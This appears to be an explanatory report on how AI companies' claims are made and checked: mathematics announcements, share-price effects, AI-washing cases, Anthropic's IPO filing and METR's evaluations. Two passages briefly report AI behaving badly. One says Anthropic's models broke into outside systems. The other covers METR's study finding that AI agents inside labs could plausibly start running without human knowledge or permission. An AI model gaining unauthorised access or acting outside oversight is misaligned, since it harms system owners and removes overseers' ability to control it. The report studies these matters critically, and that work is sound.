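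MIT's statement removes one piece of evidence that AI helps materials scientists, but it doesn't show that AI fails to help them. A forecaster who had relied on the paper should go back to what they believed before reading it.

### From the Erdős blunder to proofs a computer can check

Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks which of the hundreds of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős have been solved. In October 2025 Mark Sellke of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open" there, and had made progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, repeated the claim but described the ten problems as "previously unsolved". Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had only found existing papers, unknown to Bloom, that solved the problems. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for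 Hype* covers the episode.

The problems were "listed as open", but Weil's post wrongly called them "previously unsolved". The exaggeration came from a small change in wording between two colleagues' posts, before any journalist was involved. GPT-5 had found existing proofs in the literature, which was still useful because finding a forgotten proof can save a mathematician months of work. Weil deleted his post.

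The blunder was evidence about how carefully OpenAI's staff read a website, but it was very little evidence about how fast the models were improving. Some commentators still drew broader conclusions from it, including Olson (2025), whose *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* treated it as the latest sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was looking "ever fuzzier".

Seven months later OpenAI announced that a model had settled an 80-year-old problem by disproof. This time it published supporting remarks from outside mathematicians, including Bloom, as Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* points out. In September 2026 the company announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. By 21 September the same model had resolved more than 100 other long-standing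 problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* sets out further results from 26 October, including a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in geometry and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard some computing problems are.

| Date | Claim | Evidence that came with it | What happened next |
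|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 solved ten unsolved Erdős problems | A website listed the problems as open | Bloom showed that the solutions already existed |
| May 2026 | A model settled an 80-year-old problem | A proof, with remarks from outside mathematicians | Bloom, the earlier critic, supported it |
| October 2026 | A model made full or partial progress on 372 problems | Papers, many computer-checked proofs, and the number of problems tried | Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 |

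Catching a company in one exaggeration is a reason to look harder at its next announcement, but the evidence in that announcement should count for much more. Someone who decided in October 2025 to disbelieve OpenAI's next mathematical claim would have been wrong about some of the largest results in the history of mathematics. Weil's post contained no proof, but many of the 2026 results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. The computer applies the same rules to everyone's proofs, including those from a company hoping to impress investors. A reader then needs to confirm only that the formal statement matches the original problem.

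The later successes don't excuse the earlier post either, because Weil's claim was false when he made it and still is.

### Counting the failures in October 2026

The release of 6 October also addressed the complaint that companies announce the problems they solve and don't report the rest. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised statistics on how many problems were attempted. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) analysed these statistics within days in *On mass-produced math*. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI listed results on 372, or about 9%. OpenAI described 63% of those results as full solutions, which is about 234, or just under 6% of the problems tried. Another 27% were solutions to special cases. Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results.

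The achievement is remarkable, but the success rate is well below the 45% that Leech and colleagues cite from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The two sets of problems may have differed in difficulty.

Critics can also be hasty. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote the day after the release that "we know nothing about the failure rate", although OpenAI had published the number of attempts. He says he finished the essay in a rush before a flight. He had a stronger case about the method, since the company did not describe how the model was built, and only ten of the results came with prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning.

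### The mathematicians' declaration

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which Terence Tao also posted on his blog. They argue that the push to solve major outstanding problems "as a benchmark" harms mathematics. They accept that AI can now solve such problems, and do not accuse the companies of exaggerating.

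They argue that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, because nobody could do it without developing new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. They say a company that wants a headline needs only the solution, so it can rush out the result without a proper explanation or credit to earlier work, and move on to the next problem. Students then lose the problems they would have learned from, and the field gains true statements that few people understand. More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September.

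In an earlier protest, in June, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, called for action on AI's effects on research. In August mathematicians complained of research misconduct over ten results from OpenAI, Howlett reported in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. Tao's change of mind attracted notice because he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only months before. He now called the video "that infamous advertisement", according to Howlett in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*.

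The companies also have a serious case for testing models on open problems. OpenAI argues that it has to keep testing its unreleased models on mathematics and other sciences to build better tools for scientists, and it has promised to fund workshops on understanding the results. Open problems are also an unusually good test because a computer can check the proof and, provided that somebody has searched the literature properly, there is no answer key for a model to memorise.

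In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians already build on theorems they have not fully digested, so verified machine proofs give them more tools. Nguyen's employer competes in this field, but the argument can be judged without knowing that. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher with no such employer, finds the declaration naive for a different reason. Doğan argues that universities have rewarded mathematicians for output for decades, so it would be strange to blame machines for producing it efficiently.

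In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but not that understanding is the one right priority. He writes that some mathematicians solve problems to gain understanding, while others, including him, seek understanding to solve problems. He also discloses that OpenAI has given him free and early access to its models but has never paid him. In *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, Cowen (2026) responds as an economist. He expects enormous benefits from AI for his own field but finds it disturbing that economists may no longer carry its ideas in their heads.

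OpenAI changed some of its habits, consulting an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton before the October release. But a Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *Математичні рішення OpenAI не відповідають галузевим стандартам*, points out that the group's first request was for companies to stop testing hard mathematical problems on their in-house models, and that OpenAI continued the testing.

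Much of the disagreement is about what the score should measure. Open problems are a very good test of whether a model can prove things, but they show little about whether it helps people understand mathematics. A company that gets its publicity from proofs has no strong reason to measure understanding. A better benchmark for the medallists' purpose might give two groups of graduate students the same new theorem, one with an AI's explanation and one without, and test a month later what each group could do with it. This would be slower and less likely to get front-page coverage.

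### Alarm as advertising

Frightening claims attract attention as easily as hopeful ones. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its product but presents them as frightening instead of exciting. In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw connects the idea with the writer Cory Doctorow's complaint about the "mind-control ray" that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg offers investors. A critic who warns that Meta can control minds repeats the company's sales pitch. If Meta's advertising changes few people's minds, both are wrong, and the critic has helped Meta sell advertising.

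Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode with Vinsel, applies this idea to fears that AI could wipe out humanity. A machine that might end the world must be very powerful, so the warning makes the machine's makers look impressive. It also draws attention away from duller problems such as wrong answers and biased decisions.

Vinsel has identified a real weakness in some criticism, but a warning can be true even if it is useful to a company. Firms that sell smoke detectors profit from fear of fire, and fire is still dangerous. To show that a warning is false, a critic needs evidence about the danger, not about the company's motives.

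A developer's commercial motives affect how strongly its warning counts as evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. If the developer would issue a warning 90% of the time when the danger is real and 60% of the time when it isn't, the warning should raise the reader's estimate to about 27%. If the developer would warn 90% of the time in either case, because warnings are good for business, the estimate should stay at 20%. A self-serving warning can therefore be worthless as evidence, but it counts against the danger only if the developer would be less likely to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't. The same reasoning applies to a company's reassurances.

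Readers can learn more by asking what evidence supports a warning besides the developer's word. When Anthropic reported that its models had broken into outside systems, the organisations that ran those systems could check their own records for traces of the intrusion. Outsiders have nothing comparable to check when a chief executive forecasts that AI will replace most office workers. A content analysis could sort alarming AI stories by whether the evidence for what the system can do comes from anyone other than the company that built it.

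## What a claim is worth: markets, pay and the law

A claim that attracts attention can win customers, persuade investors to pay more for a company's shares, and draw in staff who take part of their pay in those shares. The sums can be large. Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026, its first sale of shares to the public, raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If good publicity had raised the offer price by 1%, the same shares would have brought in about $813 million more. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50, up from the offer price of $83, and that trading briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. At that valuation, a 1% change in the share price is worth about $20 billion.

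It is much harder to say how much of the price depends on any particular claim. Before the IPO, PitchBook (2026) used its own quality score to rate Anthropic 8.2 out of 10 and OpenAI 4.8. It divided each company's valuation by its score, got $117.7 billion per point for Anthropic and $177.5 billion for OpenAI, and concluded that investors had mispriced one of them. These figures are averages, so they don't show how much one more point would add to either valuation.

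### How an event study works

Economists usually estimate what a piece of news is worth with an event study, which compares a share's movement on the day of the news with the movement they would have expected without it. They first estimate how the share normally follows the market, often from about a year of earlier trading:

expected return = α + β × market return

Here β measures how strongly the share reacts to the market, and α is the share's average daily return when the market doesn't move. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return.

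Suppose a company with a β of 1.5 and an α of zero announces a record benchmark score. Its shares rise 4% on a day when the market rises 1%. The expected return is 1.5%, so the abnormal return is 2.5%, or $5 billion for a company worth $200 billion.

The economist next checks whether 2.5% is unusual. If the share's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2% on ordinary days, a move this large, up or down, happens by chance about one day in five. Finally, the economist looks for other news that day, such as an earnings report, that could have moved the price.

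Averaging over many announcements reduces the noise, but an incentive worth billions of dollars can still be too small to detect in the share price of a very large company. With 30 announcements and a daily standard deviation of 1.5%, the average has a standard error of about 0.27%. If each announcement added 0.5% to the value of a $2 trillion company, or $10 billion, the study would still miss the effect more often than not.

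### Alphabet in 2023 and Nvidia in 2025

In February 2023 Google advertised its new chatbot, Bard, using an answer that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with taking the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. Another telescope had taken them in 2004. On 8 February, the day the press reported the error, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell 7.7%, cutting the company's market value by about $100 billion.

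The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 1.1% that day. With a β of 1.2, Alphabet's expected return would have been −1.3% and its abnormal return −6.4%, a loss of more than $80 billion. But Microsoft had presented a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot the day before, and Google's AI event in Paris, held on the day of the fall, disappointed many viewers. Investors may have worried much more about competition in search than about a mistake in astronomy. We can't separate these explanations using a single day's price, so the $100 billion loss shouldn't be attributed to one false sentence.

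Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, lost 17% of its market value, about $590 billion, on 27 January 2025. The fall is usually attributed to the Chinese company DeepSeek showing that it could build a strong model cheaply, although DeepSeek had released that model, R1, a week earlier and had published its best-known cost figure in December. That delay fits poorly with the assumption in event studies that prices react quickly to public information. The main news that weekend was a sign of public attention, the rise of DeepSeek's app to the top of Apple's US download chart. Nvidia's shares rose almost 9% the next day.

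The cost figure also covered less than many readers assumed. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip use by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.6 million for training V3, the model on which it built R1. DeepSeek stated in its report that this excluded earlier research and experiments, so even a correct figure could be a poor guide to what a competitor would spend to do the same work from the beginning.

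### What larger studies have found

Studies of many companies are more informative, though they measure different things. In *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang compared US companies whose employees do work that generative AI could assist or replace with companies whose employees mostly do other work. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first group's shares earned about 0.4 percentage points more per day. This suggests that investors thought the technology mattered, but the result depends on one release date. That day, 30 November 2022, the head of the US central bank also signalled slower interest rate rises, and the whole market jumped. Comparing companies within an industry reduces this problem, but testing the result on a second event with a different date would be better.

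Lui, Lee and Ngai (2022), in *Impact of artificial intelligence investment on firm value*, studied 62 listed US companies that announced investments in AI in the years before ChatGPT was released. The companies' shares fell by an average of 1.77% on the day of the announcement. Investors may have expected the projects to cost more than they would earn.

The clearest evidence that investors will pay for a label comes from the dotcom boom. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) found that shares in companies that changed to an internet-style name gained about 74% more than expected in the ten days around the announcement. The gain was similar regardless of how much of their business was on the internet. That was an extreme period and many of the companies were small, so there is little reason to expect a 74% gain from adding "AI" to a name today.

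None of these studies isolates the effect of a developer's claim about how well its model performs. Until recently, researchers couldn't have done this for OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither had publicly traded shares. Their shareholders' stock prices are a poor substitute. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14%, but both have much larger businesses of their own. Anthropic's shares now have a daily price, but it will take months of trading to estimate how they normally behave.

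### Researchers as owners

Employees who test a model often own part of the company that sells it. Some Anthropic employees had sold shares privately to investors before the IPO, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Dina reports that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading.

A researcher with 20,000 shares would have held $1.66 million in stock at the offer price and $2.23 million when trading opened. If she sold 10% at the opening price, she would have received $223,000 and kept about $2 million in shares. A safety report that then lowered the price by 2% would cost her about $40,000. Few reports would have that effect, and she may care far more about getting the result right. Still, the Royal Society's journals would require her to declare the shares, while system cards usually don't list their authors' holdings.

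The managers who decide what to publish often own much more. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US companies file before selling shares to the public, a company set up by Anthropic's seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A separate trust, whose members are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect most of the board. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

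Shares can also discourage criticism from former employees. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had used its exit documents to threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it dropped the provision. The threat could still have kept people quiet, because the shares were most of some employees' wealth.

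Job offers also give a financial stake to people who don't yet work for a developer. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A Meta executive replied that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few leadership roles came with offers that large. The two companies were competing for the same people, so neither was a neutral source. Even much smaller offers would give a doctoral student another reason not to embarrass a possible employer. Disclosure rules don't cover jobs that people only hope to get.

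Outside organisations can acquire a stake in a developer too. Anthropic's accounts for the third quarter of 2026 include $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A non-profit evaluator that held donated shares would gain from a higher share price, just as an employee would.

### Bets on rankings

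People who own no shares can also make money from a model's rank. On prediction markets, users buy contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* pays out on the company that ranks first on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. If every other tie-break fails, the company whose name comes first alphabetically wins. Accrue's *Which company has second best AI model end of December?* lists a similar 2025 bet on second place, which used the ranking without Arena's correction for answer style.

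These rules are precise, but "best" in the contract's title means only "highest Arena score on the day". In October 2026, Google's odds of winning that month's Polymarket contract were 70% and OpenAI's were below 1%, according to *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026). The odds were a forecast of one leaderboard, though the article treated them as a judgement of the companies' technical strength. A company could have had the best model for programming or medicine and still have been a poor bet.

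For a researcher, prediction markets on AI model rankings have an advantage over share prices because they depend only on rank. Nvidia's share price reflects expectations about sales, interest rates and export rules as well as AI progress. In a ranking market, Meta's chance rose from about 1.5% to 3.5% after it launched its Muse Wonder models. That change measures how the launch affected the expected ranking, but not how much money the launch was worth to Meta.

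Another set of contracts, on the exchange Kalshi, pays out on which company has the highest average coding score on the LiveBench benchmark at 10 a.m. New York time on 31 December 2026. In August, traders were offering close to 60 cents for Anthropic, while a panel of eight experts gave Anthropic a median chance of 35% and OpenAI 36.7%, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). If the panel was right, someone who paid 60 cents would lose about 25 cents on average. The panel also gave a 9.5% chance to companies without a Kalshi contract, and if one of them wins, all nine contracts pay nothing.

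These bets create an incentive to misuse private information. An employee who knows that an unreleased model has beaten every competitor in private tests could buy contracts at 4 cents and collect a dollar for each one. Bettors could also try to influence an Arena ranking by asking anonymous models to identify themselves, as the leaderboard's auditors did, and voting for the company they had bet on. A fixed benchmark is harder to manipulate this way because it doesn't count votes.

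### OpenAI's two revenue figures

Companies can choose how to count revenue, even though it sounds more objective than a benchmark score. Reports of OpenAI's annualised revenue differed by about $20 billion without a matching fall in sales. In September 2026 news outlets put the figure at $70 billion, but Reuters' *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion* cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that OpenAI told investors in October it was almost $50 billion for September.

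Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains the difference. When a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's AI through a cloud company, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some of these sales. US accounting rules allow both methods, depending on who controls the sale and is responsible for delivering the service. Investors wanted a figure they could compare with Anthropic's, so OpenAI's $70 billion counted those sales in full.

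If OpenAI receives 20% of what these customers pay, their spending would have to total $25 billion a year to explain the gap. OpenAI would count $5 billion of that under its own method and all $25 billion under Anthropic's.

The larger figure was reasonable for comparing the two companies but misleading as a statement of OpenAI's revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion at an annual rate. The two companies had roughly equal revenue when counted the same way, but Anthropic appears to be more than a third larger when each company uses its own method. As with Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a fair comparison needs one method for both companies.

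It isn't clear who left out the explanation. The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) says OpenAI itself had indicated the higher figure. Mills describes it as information that investors received for a particular comparison. OpenAI may have given investors the context and then been unable to control how the press presented the number.

Anthropic's accounts can also support very different headlines. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, of which $94 billion was an accounting adjustment for financing agreements. Mowshowitz, writing before the third-quarter figures came out, called the company profitable because it had taken in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half. Rijo reported an operating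 profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The operating figures are the best starting point for judging whether the business covers its running costs.

### What counts as a false claim about AI

US law distinguishes checkable statements from vague praise, which lawyers call puffery. "Our detector is 98% accurate" is a factual claim. "Our most exciting model yet" is puffery, because no test could show that it is false and courts assume that sensible buyers don't rely on it. Many AI announcements fall in between. For example, "the world's most capable model" sounds measurable, but a company could defend it by choosing a suitable benchmark.

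AI washing means misleading investors or customers about a product's use of AI or what that AI can do. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, have brought most of the best-known cases. These are some of the main settlements from 2024 and 2025.

| Company and agency | What it claimed | What the agency found | Penalty |
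|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, SEC, March 2024 | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It did not have the AI it described | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions, SEC, March 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It could not support the claim | $175,000 |
| DoNotPay, FTC, September 2024 | It offered a "robot lawyer" | It had not tested whether the service matched a human lawyer | $193,000 |
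| Evolv, FTC, November 2024 | Its AI scanners detected weapons while ignoring harmless objects | The scanners missed some weapons and flagged harmless items | No fine; some schools could cancel contracts |
| IntelliVision, FTC, December 2024 | Its face recognition had no racial or gender bias | It lacked the evidence | No fine |
| Presto Automation, SEC, January 2025 | Its AI removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help | No fine |
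| Workado, FTC, April 2025 | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | Testing found 53% on general text | No fine |

The most serious allegations involve defrauding investors. In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he raised more than $42 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers overseas completed them by hand and the automation rate was effectively zero. A criminal conviction can bring a prison sentence, which may deter a rich founder more than a fine would.

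The penalties in the table are tiny compared with the value of a leading AI company. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim of this kind, but it can impose an order and seek fines if the company breaks it. None of the cases in the table concerns a leading developer's benchmark scores. They mostly involve small companies whose claims were easy to disprove, for example because the software did not exist or humans were doing the work. They provide little evidence of how often larger companies mislead people in ways that are harder to check.

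A claim that later turns out to be true can still violate FTC law, because an advertiser must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. Making a claim without that basis is close to the definition of hype, so the January announcement based on 30 X-rays could break the rule even though a later trial confirmed it. In securities fraud cases, by contrast, investors or the SEC must show that a company's statement was false or misleading when it was made, not just poorly supported.

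### What changes in a securities filing

A company that sells shares to the public faces stricter liability for its registration statement than for most of its publicity. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over an important false statement or a misleading omission without proving intent to deceive. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too, unless they investigated carefully. A special protection for companies' forecasts doesn't cover IPOs. But the cover of Anthropic's filing states that the SEC has not judged its "accuracy or adequacy", and that it is a crime to say otherwise.

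Securities rules affect what a company says even before its filing is public. When Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential draft filing on 1 June, it disclosed little more than the type of shares and that it had not set their number or price. It cited the SEC rule that permits such notices and did not praise its models.

Anthropic's public SEC filing gave 90 pages to risk (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). One risk it named was that the company's own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). A company has a strong legal reason to list every serious danger, because investors can't easily complain later about a risk it disclosed. But liability doesn't determine how much emphasis each danger gets, so even a complete list can leave readers unsure which risks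 the company takes most seriously. Mowshowitz found that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger so that Anthropic would sound like a normal company.

Anthropic's changes to one passage illustrate this caution. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in one year, and if AI could plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared three versions of the filing.

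| Date | What the filing said about faster progress |
|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in time before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last version of the filing says that the decision did not rest on what Anthropic had observed from current models. The day before, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that the company did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy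 page.

A headline that Anthropic's AI had doubled the speed of progress would have overstated the filing. Anthropic labelled its statement as an expectation but did not say which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. It had also removed forecasts for future models from METR's public assessment, so outsiders can't judge whether the expectation is reasonable.

Meeting its own safety threshold could both help and hurt Anthropic commercially. Investors can expect better products from faster research, and Mowshowitz considers AI that improves AI to be the company's core business plan. But meeting the threshold also brings extra safety work and perhaps attention from regulators. The law also gives Anthropic a reason to disclose, since a company that expected to cross its own safety threshold and sold shares without saying so would risk a lawsuit. The decision appeared nine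 days before the shares began trading, which fits this legal motive, but Anthropic may simply have finished its analysis then.

Investors can sue over a false statement in a blog post or a system card, as well as in a securities filing, if it affected the share price, though they then have to prove that the company knew it was false or was reckless. Lawyers in such cases often use event studies to show how much the statement moved the price. A lawsuit over a benchmark score could therefore produce a much better estimate of what such a claim is worth, because the court could order the company to hand over its unpublished results.

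## Who pays outside evaluators and who controls what they publish

A court can make a company hand over unpublished results, but only after somebody has sued. An outside evaluator can see them much earlier if the company gives it access, and by late 2026 some developers were doing so. Anthropic had given one evaluator's staff laptops and desks. This access lets an evaluator check claims that no customer could test, such as how much AI speeds up the company's own research, but it also gives the evaluator a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

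### Five kinds of dependence

A developer that hires its own evaluator recreates the issuer-pays problem of credit ratings, in which companies pay the agencies that rate them. METR, the non-profit whose 2025 trial found that AI tools slowed programmers down, avoids this by relying mainly on donations. It states on its website that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. Apollo Research, another evaluator, argues by contrast in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be fairly paid for their work. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that donations are unpredictable and too small for the job, and proposes a common fund paid for by developers.

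METR does accept "significant free tokens" from developers, who let it run their models without charge. (A token is a short piece of text, the unit in which companies bill for their models.) Suppose an evaluator that takes no money from developers spends $10 million a year and uses another $3 million worth of free tokens. Developers then supply almost a quarter of its resources.

Access is harder to replace than money. An evaluator that loses a donor can look for another, but only Anthropic can show it Anthropic's internal records. An evaluator that hopes to return next year has a reason to be tactful even if the company never threatens anything.

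People also move between developers and evaluators. An evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer may judge it leniently, and one who left a developer in anger may judge it harshly.

Donors, too, may own part of an AI company. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and donors who follow the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That fund's main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. As worded on its website, METR's ban on donations from developers' employees does not cover outside investors. But METR has so many donors that losing one would probably hurt it less than losing access to a leading developer.

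### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its largest study of a single company, METR examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of that speed came from AI itself. METR published the results on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

METR's study of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, though Anthropic could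 decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Anthropic could not veto these conclusions, but it had a contractual right to redact any non-public information from the public report. METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It reported that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR listed what it could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

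The remaining evidence is mainly an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on it since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods of analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. A sceptic with only these figures could defend an estimate well below two, and METR can't publish the evidence that might change the sceptic's mind. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

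According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as protecting commercial secrets.

METR also disclosed three facts about the process that readers could not have discovered themselves. First, one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Second, METR warned that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Third, Anthropic dropped a planned check partway through the process, which would have examined how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe.

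The dropped check is the most troubling of the three. The public lost an independent answer to a question in which Anthropic, a company that advertises its concern for safety, has an obvious interest. No finding was suppressed, because METR had not reached one, and Anthropic may have had a good reason. At least readers know METR had planned the check, which they would not have learned if the agreement had covered only finished results.

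### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Brinsa reports that Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. There, the company gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

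The public wording was consistent with 1.97, but few readers would have guessed that the estimate was so close to a doubling. This mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold at about a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

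METR published this correction two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, which is some evidence of independence. The conclusion also went against what METR's staff had expected. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, of METR, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, wrote publicly that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Five days after METR's report, Anthropic stated in a filing that it had met the threshold.

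But a company selling shares may not mind hearing that it is progressing faster than it said. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR's mission also concerns the danger of losing control of AI, so a finding of rapid acceleration fits the worries of its staff and donors. The August correction is therefore a weaker test of independence than a finding that would have embarrassed Anthropic without benefiting investors.

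In a February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, citing a survey of how its staff used them. METR (2026) replied in a review published in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. It said the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative answer. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests. It published both its review of the original report and an updated version that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended that people read the original review.

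These reviews show that METR will criticise a company on which it depends. They can't show what it left out.

### What METR admits it held back

METR has described some of its own omissions. In February and March 2026, it studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, METR concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation very hard to shut down.

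None of the four companies had a right to approve the report. But METR writes that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected the study's design and some judgement calls. METR set a "relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stands by its conclusions.

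This is the closest thing to direct evidence of bias in METR's published work, but it isn't conclusive, because a careful editor would also cut weak and irrelevant claims. If METR cut weak criticisms but kept equally weak praise, the report is too favorable. Outsiders would need to see the drafts to find out.

The companies could also leave without the public knowing. METR first wrote a private report for each participant, and a company could withdraw at any time before it approved the release of its non-public information. If six companies joined such a study and the two with the most to hide left after reading their private reports, the public report would cover only the other four, and readers would not know that any had left. There is no sign that this happened, but METR's agreements would have allowed it.

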